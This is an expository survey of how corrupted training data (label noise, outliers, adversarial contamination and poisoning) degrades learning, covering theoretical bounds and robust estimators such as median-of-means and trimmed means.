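# Corrupted training data: how accuracy falls as the corrupted share grows, and which learning methods resist it

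## Kinds of corrupted training data and how their effect is measured

Corrupted training data are samples in a machine learning training set that do not come from the distribution the model should learn. For example, a photograph of a cat may be labeled "dog", a broken thermometer may report 9,999 degrees, or an attacker may plant documents to change the trained model's behavior. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1960s, starting with estimates as simple as an average. Corruption is harder to avoid in machine learning because training sets are often too large to check by hand. *Robust supervised learning with coordinate gradient descent* (Gaïffas and Merad, 2022) cites a rule of thumb from older literature that outliers make up 1% to 10% of a typical dataset, and more in some applications.

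The corruption fraction, η (written ε in many papers), is the share of training samples that are bad in this sense. Most research on the subject is about how fast a model's accuracy falls as η grows, and how much of that fall a different training method would have prevented.

### Training, loss and the clean test set

In supervised learning, each training sample pairs an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, with a label, which is the answer the model should give. Labels are categories in classification and numbers in regression. A loss function measures the error of a prediction against its label. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, and the squared loss is the squared difference between the predicted number and the true one. A model's risk is its expected loss over the distribution the data come from. That distribution is unknown, so standard training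 instead minimises the average loss on the training samples, a method called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Excess risk is the amount by which the chosen model's risk on clean data exceeds that of the best model in the same model class.

Gradient descent is the usual way to search for parameters with a low loss. For each sample, the computer works out which small change in the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest. It averages these gradients over the samples, moves the parameters a short step the opposite way, and repeats. The average is vulnerable to corrupted data because it gives corrupted and correct samples equal weight, and a single sample with a large enough gradient can shift it by any amount.

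Researchers need an uncorrupted test set to measure how much corruption lowers accuracy. Gaïffas and Merad split each dataset into 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing, and corrupted only the training part. Noisy test labels can make classifiers look closer in accuracy than they are. Suppose there are two classes and 40% of the test labels are flipped at random. A classifier with a true error rate of r then disagrees with the test labels at a rate of 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r), which is 42% when r is 10% and 46% when r is 30%. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 4, and a perfect classifier appears to be wrong 40% of the time.

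### What changes, and who chooses it

Corruption can affect the label, the input or both, and some kinds are much harder to withstand than others. Linear regression has long had remedies for grossly wrong labels. One is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few such labels have limited influence on the fit. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, point out that these remedies fail completely when even one input has a gross error. The gradient multiplies the prediction error by the input, so capping the error does not help if the input is a million times too large.

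How the bad samples are selected also matters. A storage fault corrupts records regardless of their content, while human annotators make mistakes that depend on the sample they are labeling. In data poisoning, an attacker chooses which samples to corrupt. According to *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), noise differs from poisoning because a random process determines which samples can be corrupted and no budget set in advance limits their number. A poisoner has such a budget and chooses which samples to use it on.

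Some models combine random and adversarial corruption. In malicious classification noise, each sample has an independent probability η of being exposed to an adversary, who may then give it any label. With plenty of data, this adversary can corrupt only about a share η of any one class or region of inputs, whereas a poisoner with the same overall share can concentrate all of it in one class or region.

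### Label noise

Symmetric label noise changes labels at random, with every wrong class equally likely. With K classes and noise rate η, a label stays right with probability 1 − η and turns into each wrong class with probability η/(K − 1). Under a second convention, the new label comes from all K classes, including the true one, so a label is right with probability 1 − η + η/K. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls the first version "symm-exc" and the second "symm-inc". *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022) uses the second. On ten classes, "40% symmetric noise" therefore means 40% wrong labels under the first convention and 36% under the second. With two classes, the second figure drops to 20%.

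Asymmetric label noise mostly changes labels to particular wrong classes, usually similar ones, such as truck to car, cat to dog, or deer to horse. The difference from symmetric noise matters most when η is large. *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (2021) states that under symmetric noise (in the version that excludes the true class), the right label remains the most common one for each class as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. If all the errors for a class go to a single similar class, the wrong label becomes as common as the right one at 50%.

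Both models give every picture of a cat the same chance of being mislabeled. With instance-dependent label noise, the chance varies from one input to the next, and ambiguous inputs get more wrong labels. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produced such noise by degrading clean images by known amounts, passing them to a pool of classifiers and averaging the classifiers' votes. Lowering the contrast hides a dog's fur and snout, leaving a silhouette that could be a black cat. Thickening the strokes of a handwritten 4 closes its top and turns it into a 9. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of these datasets in ways that did not show up under comparable levels of noise from unreliable raters, so the noise rate alone evidently does not determine how hard a dataset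 is.

In open-set noise, a sample's true class is missing from the list of classes, so no available label is correct.

### Outliers and heavy tails

An uninformative outlier is a sample whose values have been replaced with ones that carry no information about the task. In their experiments, Gaïffas and Merad corrupted a share η of the rows, chosen uniformly at random. They replaced categorical values with randomly drawn categories. For the numerical columns, they picked one of three replacements with equal probability: ordinary values from each column plus a very large random disturbance, a point pushed away from the column averages along one fixed direction, or a point pushed away in a fresh random direction. They treated the label as one more column, so it was corrupted too. They included the fixed direction because outliers that share a direction don't cancel in an average, as outliers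 in random directions partly do.

Extreme values are common in heavy-tailed data, but they are not errors. Lecué and Lerasle call them "stochastic outliers", genuine observations that look like mistakes, and distinguish them from adversarial outliers, about which they assume nothing. Discarding genuine extremes can bias the result.

Keeping them in an ordinary average can also make the estimate less reliable. If we know only that the variance is finite, the margin of error needed for an average of n values to fall within it of the true mean with probability 1 − δ can be as wide as a constant times 1/√(nδ). Reducing the risk of a larger error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 can then widen the margin tenfold, compared with an increase of about half for bell-shaped (Gaussian) data.

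### Two models of contamination

To prove guarantees, theorists must specify what the corruption can do, and two models are standard. In Huber's contamination model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each sample comes from the mixture (1 − η)P + ηQ, where P is the distribution to learn and Q is any other distribution, chosen by an adversary before the data are drawn. In the strong contamination model, the adversary inspects all n samples drawn from P and replaces up to ηn of them with anything.

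The number of bad samples is random in Huber's model. With 1,000 samples and η at 10%, it averages 100 and usually falls between about 80 and 120. The strong model caps the number of bad samples, but the adversary may know the data, the true model and even the learning algorithm, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes. This adversary can also delete samples.

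*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives an extreme example of what deleting data can do. A distribution on the number line puts probability η on its mean and spreads the rest so that no other value ever repeats. With clean data, a learner can find the mean by waiting for a value to appear twice. An adversary who deletes the repeats removes the only information that identifies the mean.

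Even Huber's weaker adversary can cause error that no amount of data removes. Diakonikolas and Kane show this with two Gaussian distributions whose means differ by a small amount, proportional to η. The distributions overlap almost entirely, and each has only about η of probability that the other lacks. Whichever Gaussian is the true one, the adversary adds the part found only in the other, which makes the two mixtures identical. A learner with infinite data still cannot tell which mean is the true one, so in at least one of the two cases its estimate is off by at least half the distance between the means.

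### Reading a degradation curve

A degradation curve plots test accuracy or test error against η. Gaïffas and Merad's classification curves cover η from 0 to 40% on six datasets, and each point is the median accuracy over ten training runs.

The height of a curve at η = 0 is performance on clean data, and robust methods sometimes start lower. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) describes a well-known example. The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label, and the mean absolute error is one minus that probability. Networks trained with the mean absolute error resist wrong labels much better, but they often do worse when the labels are clean because they train slowly and underfit. The curves for two such methods can cross, in which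 case the better method depends on how much of the data is corrupted.

The slope of the error curve near zero measures how much harm the first few bad samples do. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, gives an error of order 1/√n + η for the median of n values from a Gaussian with variance 1, even under strong contamination. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and Kamath calls the second the "cost of contamination". Four times as much data halves the first term but doesn't change the second, so a bigger dataset lowers the start of the error curve without flattening it. The error also need not grow linearly with η. If P is known only to have bounded variance, the unavoidable error from contamination is of order √η, which rises fastest near zero, so the first 1% of corruption does as much harm as the next 3%.

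At higher noise rates, some accuracy curves drop towards the level of guessing. For symmetric noise on ten classes, this has to happen by 90% noise, where all ten labels are equally common whatever the image shows. For one-to-one swaps between similar classes, the risk comes at 50%, so a curve that stops at 40% would miss both drops.

### Why equal fractions can be unequal doses

Accuracy curves plotted against the same corrupted share, η, may not be comparable, because experiments introduce bad data in different ways. Most replace good samples with bad ones, so raising η also reduces the amount of good data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) instead kept the whole clean set and added randomly labelled images to it. With 10,000 clean images and η at ten elevenths, or 91%, replacement leaves about 900 clean images, while addition keeps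 all 10,000 and adds 100,000 randomly labelled ones. When Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects, losing correct examples reduced accuracy more than adding wrong ones.

The 91% figure also overstates the corruption, because random labels are sometimes correct. With ten classes, about 10,000 of the 100,000 random labels are correct by chance, so 82% of all the labels are wrong. Even at the highest ratio these researchers tried, 100 random labels for each clean one, 11 of every 101 labels are correct.

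The content of the bad samples also matters. Rolnick and colleagues diluted CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with three kinds of randomly labelled image. Pictures from the related collection CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy about half as much as mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures did. Images of white noise had no appreciable effect however many were added, presumably because they look nothing like the test photographs. The noise had the same average brightness and spread as the real pictures, so this result gives no reason to expect that a linear model would be unaffected by extremely large values.

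### The breakdown point

The numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean and a median of 4. If the 6 is changed to 6,000,000, the mean jumps to about 1.2 million, but the median is still 4. The median stays at 4 even if the 5 is also changed to something huge. It becomes huge only when at least three of the five numbers are huge.

The breakdown point is the smallest corruption fraction at which an estimator's error can become arbitrarily large. *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives it as 1/n for the mean of n values and ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n for the median, where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, these are one fifth for the mean and three fifths for the median, and for long lists they approach 0 and one half. Some authors add bad values to an intact list instead of replacing good ones. Lecué and Lerasle do this and get 1/(N + 1) for the mean of N good values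 and exactly one half for the median. The breakdown points of median-of-means and trimmed means, two robust averages used in machine learning, depend on how many blocks or how much trimming the user chooses.

A method can have a high breakdown point and still give poor estimates. For example, a procedure that ignores the data and always returns 7 never breaks down. Lecué and Lerasle therefore propose counting how many outliers a method can tolerate before it loses a chosen level of accuracy, which is much closer to what a degradation curve shows.

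Classification needs this kind of adjustment anyway, since test error cannot exceed 100%, however extreme the parameters become. The 0–1 loss is limited in a similar way. Lecué and Lerasle show that k outliers among N samples change any classifier's average 0–1 loss by at most 2k/N. But finding the classifier that minimises this loss is computationally intractable in general, so in practice people minimise smoother substitutes such as the logistic loss. These have no upper limit, so a single bad sample can again outweigh all the rest.

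## What theory proves about classifiers trained on wrong labels

With unlimited computing time, a learner could always find the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels. The harm done by wrong labels would then depend mostly on how the errors were placed. Given enough data, the learner could get arbitrarily close to the correct classifier even if nearly half the labels were wrong, as long as the errors were random. But if an adversary placed the errors, a few percent of bad samples could keep the classifier's error rate above a fixed minimum, regardless of the amount of data.

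### Random flips leave the ranking unchanged

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied the simplest case, known as random classification noise. This is symmetric label noise with two classes, so each label flips with probability η. Noisy training labels distort a classifier's score just as noisy test labels do. A classifier with a true error rate of e disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong, so

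disagreement rate = (1 − η)e + η(1 − e) = η + (1 − 2η)e.

At 30% noise, classifiers with true error rates of 0, 5% and 20% disagree with 30%, 32% and 38% of the labels. The gaps shrink, but the order stays the same. For any noise rate η below one half, the classifier with the lowest expected disagreement is therefore also the most accurate, even if none of the available classifiers is perfect. At exactly one half, every classifier has an expected disagreement of 50% and the labels carry no information, while above one half the order reverses.

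### What the noise costs in data

A learner with a finite sample can only estimate these disagreement rates, and smaller gaps between them require more accurate estimates. Suppose the family of rules includes a perfect one and the goal is a true error below ε (here the target error, not the corruption fraction). The perfect rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, while any rule with a true error of ε or more disagrees with at least η + ε(1 − 2η). The gap is therefore at least ε(1 − 2η), and if every estimate is off by less than half of that, ERM will pick a rule with a true error below ε.

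Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, gives the sample size needed for one rule. Dividing the permitted probability of failure, δ, among all |H| rules in the family gives the size for all of them at once. In the form that Diochnos proves, Angluin and Laird's bound is

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

Raising the noise rate η from 20% to 40% cuts 1 − 2η from 0.6 to 0.2, which multiplies the bound on sample size by nine. For a family of about a million rules (2²⁰), a target error of 10% and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 3,800 samples with no noise, 10,600 at 20% noise, 95,800 at 40% and 9.6 million at 49%.

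These sample sizes are sufficient, but fewer samples may be enough. With clean labels, a learner can discard every rule that gets any sample wrong, and about 185 samples are then enough for the same family. With even one wrong label, this method may discard the perfect rule. Laird later improved the bound for noisy labels so that it grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For classifiers with a linear boundary, *Noise in Classification* (2020) puts the sample size at order d/ε under random noise and order d/ε² when nothing restricts how the labels arise, where d measures the richness of the family. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), the number of samples needed must grow as η approaches one half.

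The learner does not need to know η in advance. The perfect rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, so the lowest disagreement rate in the family is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird used this in a procedure that guesses an upper limit on η of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, drawing a larger sample each time, and stops when the lowest disagreement rate falls clearly below the guess. The procedure relies on the family containing a perfect rule. Without that guarantee, a lowest rate of 30% could mean 30% noise, or 20% noise and a best rule that is wrong on one input in six.

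### More than two classes

With k classes, a wrong prediction can match a wrong label by luck. Under symmetric noise that excludes the true class, this happens with probability η/(k − 1), and the same calculation gives

disagreement rate = η + (1 − kη/(k − 1))e.

The factor in front of e stays positive until η reaches (k − 1)/k, which is also where the true class stops being the most common label. Moderate noise also shrinks the gaps between classifiers less when there are more classes. At 40% noise, the gaps shrink to 20% of their clean size with two classes, but only to 56% with ten.

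One-to-one swaps are different, because the score then depends on which mistakes a classifier makes. Suppose each class has one partner, like truck and car, and 40% of labels move to the partner. Predicting the true class disagrees with 40% of the labels, predicting the partner with 60%, and predicting anything else with all of them. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of inputs, always in favour of the partner, scores 42%. One that is wrong on only 5%, never in favour of the partner, scores 43% and so ranks lower despite being more accurate. A perfect classifier still has the best score, 40%, and would rank first for any η below one half. Swaps below that limit therefore do no lasting harm if the family contains a perfect classifier, but if it doesn't, they can lead a learner to choose a less accurate classifier over a more accurate one.

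### Noise that varies from input to input

Angluin and Laird gave an example of how ERM can fail when some inputs have noisier labels than others. Two inputs, a and b, make up 10% and 90% of the data, and both are truly positive. Noise flips 60% of a's labels and 48% of b's. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that classifies input a as negative and b as positive disagrees with only 47.2%. ERM therefore picks the wrong rule, even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong.

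Massart noise, a form of instance-dependent noise, excludes such cases by keeping every input's flip probability at or below a ceiling that is less than one half. Each mistake on an input with flip probability η(x) then adds 1 − 2η(x) to the disagreement rate, weighted by how common the input is. This amount is always positive, so a perfect rule has the lowest disagreement rate. The sample bound above still holds with the ceiling in place of η. However, the order of imperfect rules can change, because mistakes on noisy inputs add less to the disagreement rate than mistakes on clean ones.

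Finding a good rule efficiently turned out to be much harder than getting enough data to determine one. Halfspaces are rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) reports that until shortly before, nobody knew an efficient algorithm for learning them with even 49% error when the noise ceiling was 1%. Robert Sloan had posed a version of the question in 1988. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, by Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), gave the first efficient algorithm that works for any distribution of inputs, with an error of at most the ceiling plus ε.

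As Diochnos points out, that error counts disagreements with the noisy labels, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. If the ceiling on the flip probability is 10% but the average is 2%, a rule can meet the guarantee and still be wrong about the true class of 10% of inputs.

### When an adversary chooses the errors

Under malicious classification noise, an adversary chooses the labels of randomly selected samples. Diochnos presents a proof, due to Sloan, that the number of samples that is enough under random flipping is also enough here. Suppose every selected label has been flipped and the adversary then restores some of them. Each restored label removes one disagreement from the perfect rule's count and at most one from any other rule's, so the perfect rule still has the fewest. The adversary's best option is therefore to flip every selected label, which is the same as random noise.

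The result is very different if the adversary can also rewrite the input, a model called malicious noise. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no learner can then guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε). They summarise this by saying that 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% bad samples. The limit holds for any amount of data and computing time, and for any family of rules with at least a little variety.

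Their proof technique, the method of induced distributions, constructs two different labeling rules that produce the same distribution of data once the adversary has acted. Diochnos gives a version with two inputs, u and v. For a target error of 10%, u makes up 90% of the clean data and v makes up 10%, and the two rules agree on u but not on v. The adversary controls one sample in eleven and always submits v with the wrong label. Correctly labeled copies of v make up 10% of the other ten elevenths, which is also one sample in eleven. So v appears equally often with each label, whichever rule is true. The learner can only guess v's label, and a wrong guess gives an error of 10%.

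The limit also implies a minimum worst-case error of η/(1 − η), which is 11% for 10% malicious noise and 25% for 20%. According to Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, ERM achieves this minimum with enough data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that when η is Δ below the limit, learning takes on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ samples, so making Δ ten times smaller can take up to a hundred times as much data.

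The minimum also assumes that the classifier gives each input one fixed answer. A classifier that guesses at random between the two labels whenever it sees v is wrong on half of those inputs, for an error of 5% instead of a possible 10%. Blanc proved that, with a reasonable sample size, randomised predictions can halve the error in this way for every family of rules, which settled a question open since 1999.

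Learners that see examples of only one class tolerate much less noise. For rules that require several yes/no features to be present together, Kearns and Li showed that a learner given only positive examples cannot withstand a noise rate of ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error and n is the number of features. With 101 features and a target error of 10%, that is one bad example in a thousand. The limit applies even when the bad examples are negatives mislabelled at random.

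### Half the target error is enough for a poisoner

A poisoner also chooses which samples to corrupt, and can then do harm by changing labels alone. In an example by Diochnos, the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely, and the answer depends only on how many ones a string contains. ERM is easy to carry out here by grouping the training strings by their number of ones and giving each group its majority label. To push the error above ε, the adversary picks groups that together hold slightly more than a share ε of the strings and flips just over half of the labels in each. ERM then gets every string in those groups wrong, although the adversary has changed only slightly more than ε/2 of all the labels. For strings of 10,000 digits and a target error of 10%, changing 5.5% of the labels in a large sample is enough. Random flips at the same rate would leave the majority in every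 large group intact.

ERM's error has a limit even under the attack that Diochnos calls catastrophic for it. With enough data, the error stays at or below about 2η even if the poisoner can replace whole samples, a result that Blanc credits to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz. No classifier with fixed answers can do better in the worst case. That worst case needs a single input common enough to account for all the uncertainty, as v did above. The example with strings has no such input, so a learner that tossed a coin for each string in the contested groups, and kept to the result, would be wrong on only about half of them.

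The table gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee at η = 10% for any distribution of inputs, given unlimited data and a family that contains a perfect rule. The last three rows come from Blanc.

| Corruption | Who picks the samples | What can change | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Chance | Label | 0% | 0% |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance | Label | 0% | 0% |
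| Malicious noise | Chance | Input and label | 11% | 5.6% |
| Label poisoning | Adversary | Label | 20% | 10% |
| Strong contamination | Adversary | Input and label | 20% | 15% |

If the learner knows how the clean inputs are distributed, for instance from a trustworthy collection of unlabelled data, the 15% falls to 10%.

### When finding the best rule is too hard

All of this assumes a learner that can find the rule with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird proved that this search is NP-hard even for very simple rules, those that require a certain set of yes/no features to be present. They translated a known hard problem into training data: vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few points of a network as possible so that every link touches a chosen point. Each point gets its own feature and becomes a positive sample that lacks only that feature. Each link becomes many copies of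 a negative sample that lacks only the features of the two points it joins. The rule with the fewest disagreements then requires exactly the features of the points in a smallest cover.

Learning can be easy even when the search is hard. For these rules, a learner can test one feature at a time by looking at all the samples that lack it. If the rule requires the feature, those samples are all truly negative, so only a share η of them have positive labels. If the rule does not require it and a share q of the samples are truly positive, the share with positive labels is η + (1 − 2η)q, as in the ranking identity. Angluin and Laird used this idea to learn a much larger family of rules efficiently at any noise rate below one half. Michael Kearns later generalised it by showing that any family that can be learned efficiently from approximate averages over the data, without looking at individual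 samples, can also be learned efficiently under random label noise.

One known exception is parity, where the label indicates whether a hidden subset of the digits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is easy to learn from clean labels, but Diochnos reports that most researchers believe it is computationally hard to learn with random noise, and several cryptographic systems depend on that difficulty.

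### When training uses a smoother loss

In practice, training usually avoids the search by minimising a smoother loss, and the ranking identity does not carry over. Under the 0–1 loss, a prediction's losses against a label and against its opposite always add up to 1, so random flips cannot favour one prediction over another. Under the logistic loss, that sum grows as the prediction becomes more confident, so flipped labels penalise confidence, even in the right answer. Some noise-tolerant losses for neural networks are designed to keep the sum constant.

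Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simpler ones. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that label noise can make boosting fail for a broad group of convex (bowl-shaped) losses, including those used by AdaBoost and LogitBoost. For every such loss and every noise rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset of four samples that boosting classifies perfectly when trained without noise but gets half wrong when trained with it.

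All four samples are positive, and each has two features. One sample is (1, 0), one is (γ, 5γ), and two are identical at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number. The first feature alone classifies every sample correctly. But a large weight on that feature produces a large loss on the flipped copies of (1, 0), and the other samples are so close to zero that only large weights affect them much. Training puts the weight on the second feature instead, because (γ, 5γ) pushes that weight up more strongly than the two samples at (γ, −γ) push it down.

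With the logistic loss, 10% noise and γ = 0.03, weights of about 2.6 and 6.1 give the lowest average loss, 0.555. The samples at (γ, −γ) then score 0.03 × (2.6 − 6.1), or about −0.1, so the vote classifies them as negative. Any weights that classify all four samples correctly have an average loss of at least 0.562. More data would not help, because this calculation already uses the exact noise rate. Long and Servedio proved that boosting still fails with either of two common safeguards against overfitting, stopping early or limiting the total weight.

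The failure can also occur with more than two features. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) describes a version with 21 yes/no features in which a simple majority vote is always right. After 100 rounds on noisy labels, LogitBoost had settled on worse weights, because a mislabelled sample that looked easy counted for much more than a hard one.

The theorem shows that for every noise rate there is some dataset on which boosting fails, not that boosting fails on typical data. It also depends on the final classifier being a weighted sum. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that this restriction is the real cause of the failure, and that later work was wrong to blame convex losses alone. They kept the loss and the general boosting procedure but built other kinds of model, such as decision trees, and these learned the right rule on the same data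 at any noise rate below one half. A tree can treat each of the three distinct points separately and predict the majority label there, which is positive, whereas a weighted sum has to trade one point off against another. Long and Servedio had already noted that some boosting methods with more flexible models tolerate random noise. But the analysis by Mansour and colleagues assumes that training covers every possible input, so it does not show how well a flexible model trained on noisy labels predicts inputs it has never seen.

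## How robust averages limit the influence of outliers

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) gives every sample's gradient equal weight, so a single extreme gradient can dominate the average. Among 10,000 samples, one gradient of a million adds 100 to the average, and one of a billion adds 100,000. More data reduces the effect of an outlier of a given size, but a larger outlier can offset this.

### Why capping the prediction error is not enough

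Older remedies such as the Huber loss limit the influence of extreme labels but not of extreme inputs. Another is least absolute deviation, which minimises the sum of the absolute errors. For a linear model, both choose parameters θ that solve an equation of the form

Σ xᵢ ψ(yᵢ − xᵢ·θ) = 0,

where xᵢ is the input, yᵢ is the label, xᵢ·θ is the prediction (each input value times its parameter, added up) and ψ is a function that stops growing once the prediction error is large. For the Huber loss, ψ returns the error itself up to a cap c and then stays at c. For least absolute deviation, ψ is just the sign of the error. Nothing limits the factor xᵢ in front.

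In this example, ten correct samples each have input 1 and label 2, so the right parameter is 2. The table shows the fitted parameter after adding one bad sample with either an extreme label (input 1, label 1,000,000) or an extreme input (input 1,000, label 0).

| Method | Extreme label | Extreme input |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 90,911 | 0.00002 |
| Huber loss, cap of 1 | 2.1 | 0.00001 |
| Least absolute deviation | 2 | 0 |

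Statisticians call a sample with an extreme input a leverage point. Here it has a thousand times as much influence on the fit as a correct sample with the same capped error, so all three methods fit the bad sample rather than the other ten.

In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) simulated linear regression with 10% outliers. The outliers' labels were all zero, and their inputs were larger than the clean ones by a factor equal to the number of parameters. Huber-loss regression and least squares both did poorly as the number of parameters grew. In a classification version, they flipped the labels of outliers from one class and enlarged the inputs of those outliers in the same way. Logistic regression then learned the reverse of the correct rule, with an error rate close to 100% on clean test data.

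An older textbook on robust statistics recommends removing leverage points before training. Lecué and Lerasle object that whether a sample is an outlier depends on the loss and the model, so a cleaning step that ignores both may throw away useful data. Outliers are also hard to spot when the inputs have many dimensions.

### Averaging gradients robustly

Prasad and colleagues kept the ordinary loss and changed how training averages the gradients. The gradient of the true risk is the expected value of the per-sample gradients, so estimating it means estimating a mean, and any robust average can replace the ordinary one. Since each gradient contains both the prediction error and the input, a robust average protects against extremes in either. A leverage point that fits the model well has a small prediction error, so it may do little harm.

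Gaïffas and Merad studied three such averages. Two examples, each with twelve gradients, show how they differ. The right answer is 1 in both. In the first, eleven gradients are 1 and one is 100. In the second, which is harder, nine are 1 and three are 100.

| Average | One gradient at 100 | Three gradients at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 9.25 | 25.75 |
| Median-of-means, four blocks of three | 1 | 34, if the outliers fall in three blocks |
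| Clipped mean, 25% at each end | 1 | 1 |
| Catoni-Holland, set for a 1% failure probability | 2.9 | 20.4 |

### Median-of-means

Median-of-means shuffles the n gradients, divides them into K blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of the K averages. With K = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and with K = n it is the median of the individual gradients.

In the example, one outlier gives block averages of 1, 1, 1 and 34, whose median is 1. Three outliers in three different blocks give averages of 1, 34, 34 and 34. Their median is 34, which is further off than the ordinary mean. Random shuffling puts the three outliers in three different blocks about half the time (108 of 220 possible placements).

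A single outlier can ruin a whole block, so the method needs fewer than K/2 outliers to guarantee that most blocks are clean. Gaïffas and Merad therefore describe it as robust to a limited number of outliers, not to a fraction of the data. Their proof sets K at about 18 ln(1/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For δ = 1% that gives 82 blocks, which can withstand at most 40 outliers, whether the dataset has a thousand samples or a million. Their error bound requires even fewer outliers, at most K/12, which is six in this case.

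More blocks protect against more outliers, but each block then has fewer samples and a noisier average. For n gradients with standard deviation σ, split into K blocks, the proven upper bound on the error is σ√(24K/n), so using four times as many blocks doubles the bound.

The limit on the number of outliers comes from fixing K, the number of blocks. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, let K grow in proportion to the number of outliers and proved that median-of-means then tolerates any corruption fraction η up to 40%, even under strong contamination. For example, if η is 10% and K is 2.5 times the number of outliers, each block holds four samples and the outliers can reach at most 40% of the blocks. The adversary can then move the median only a limited number of places along the sorted list of clean block averages,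 which have a standard deviation of σ/√4. In general, each block holds 1/(2.5η) samples, so the standard deviation of the clean block averages is σ√(2.5η) and the error from contamination is of order σ√η. At η = 40%, each block holds one sample and the method becomes the plain median.

When the data are known only to have finite variance, no estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order than √η. For better-behaved data, de Juan and Mazuelas found that median-of-means can have a larger error than other estimators. The table gives the error that remains with unlimited data, up to constant factors. "Sub-Gaussian" means that extreme values are at least as rare as in a Gaussian distribution.

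| Clean data | Median-of-means | Trimmed mean | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | √η | √η | √η |
| Sub-Gaussian | η^(2/3) | η√ln(1/η) | η√ln(1/η) |
| Gaussian | η | η√ln(1/η) | η |

The weakness on sub-Gaussian data comes from skew. A skewed distribution's median differs from its mean, and averages of small blocks are still somewhat skewed. Averages of larger blocks are more symmetric, but there are fewer blocks, so the outliers corrupt a larger share of them. Reaching the errors in the table also requires a different choice of K for each row. If K is proportional to the number of outliers, the error stays at order √η even on Gaussian data.

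### Trimmed and clipped means

A trimmed mean sorts n values, removes the k smallest and k largest, and averages the rest. The clipped version, which Gaïffas and Merad use, keeps every sample but moves extreme values to a lower or upper limit. These limits are the values at positions εn and (1 − ε)n in the sorted list, where ε is the share to clip at each end. In the example, clipping 25% of twelve values at each end sets the limits at the third and ninth values. With three outliers, both limits are 1, so every value becomes 1. With a fourth outlier, the ninth value would be 100 and the clipped mean would rise to 34.

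Where the outliers fall in the dataset no longer matters, only how many there are relative to ε. Gaïffas and Merad proved that if the corruption fraction is below 1/8 and the variance is finite, the error is at most

7σ√(4η + 6 ln(4/δ)/n)

with probability 1 − δ. More data shrinks the second term but leaves an error of order √η. The constants are pessimistic: at η = 1% the bound is 1.4σ even with unlimited data.

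The proof also sets ε, the share clipped from each end, at 8η plus a small term. Because ε cannot exceed one half, this choice is impossible once η passes 1/16, or 6.25% corruption, which is half the stated limit. The proof computes the clipping limits from one half of the data and averages the other half, so that the limits are independent of the data being averaged. The software that Gaïffas and Merad released uses all the data for both steps.

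Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, proved a stronger result for the version that removes values. They set

k = ⌊ηn⌋ + ⌈ln(4/δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding down and rounding up. With 10,000 samples, 5% corruption and a 1% failure probability, k is 506, so the method discards about a tenth of the data. For large samples the proof covers any η below one half, with a constant that depends on how close η comes to that limit. Up to such constants, the error is the smallest possible for data with finite variance, and also for data with lighter or much heavier tails, all with the same k. Oliveira and colleagues knew of no other estimator of a one-dimensional mean with this property.

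The first term in k allows for up to ηn corrupted values, and the second for genuine extremes. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) shows that the best achievable errors for adversarial outliers and heavy tails coincide when η equals ln(1/δ)/n, up to constants. When η is a fixed share of the data and δ is correspondingly tiny, any optimal method for adversarial outliers is also optimal for heavy tails.

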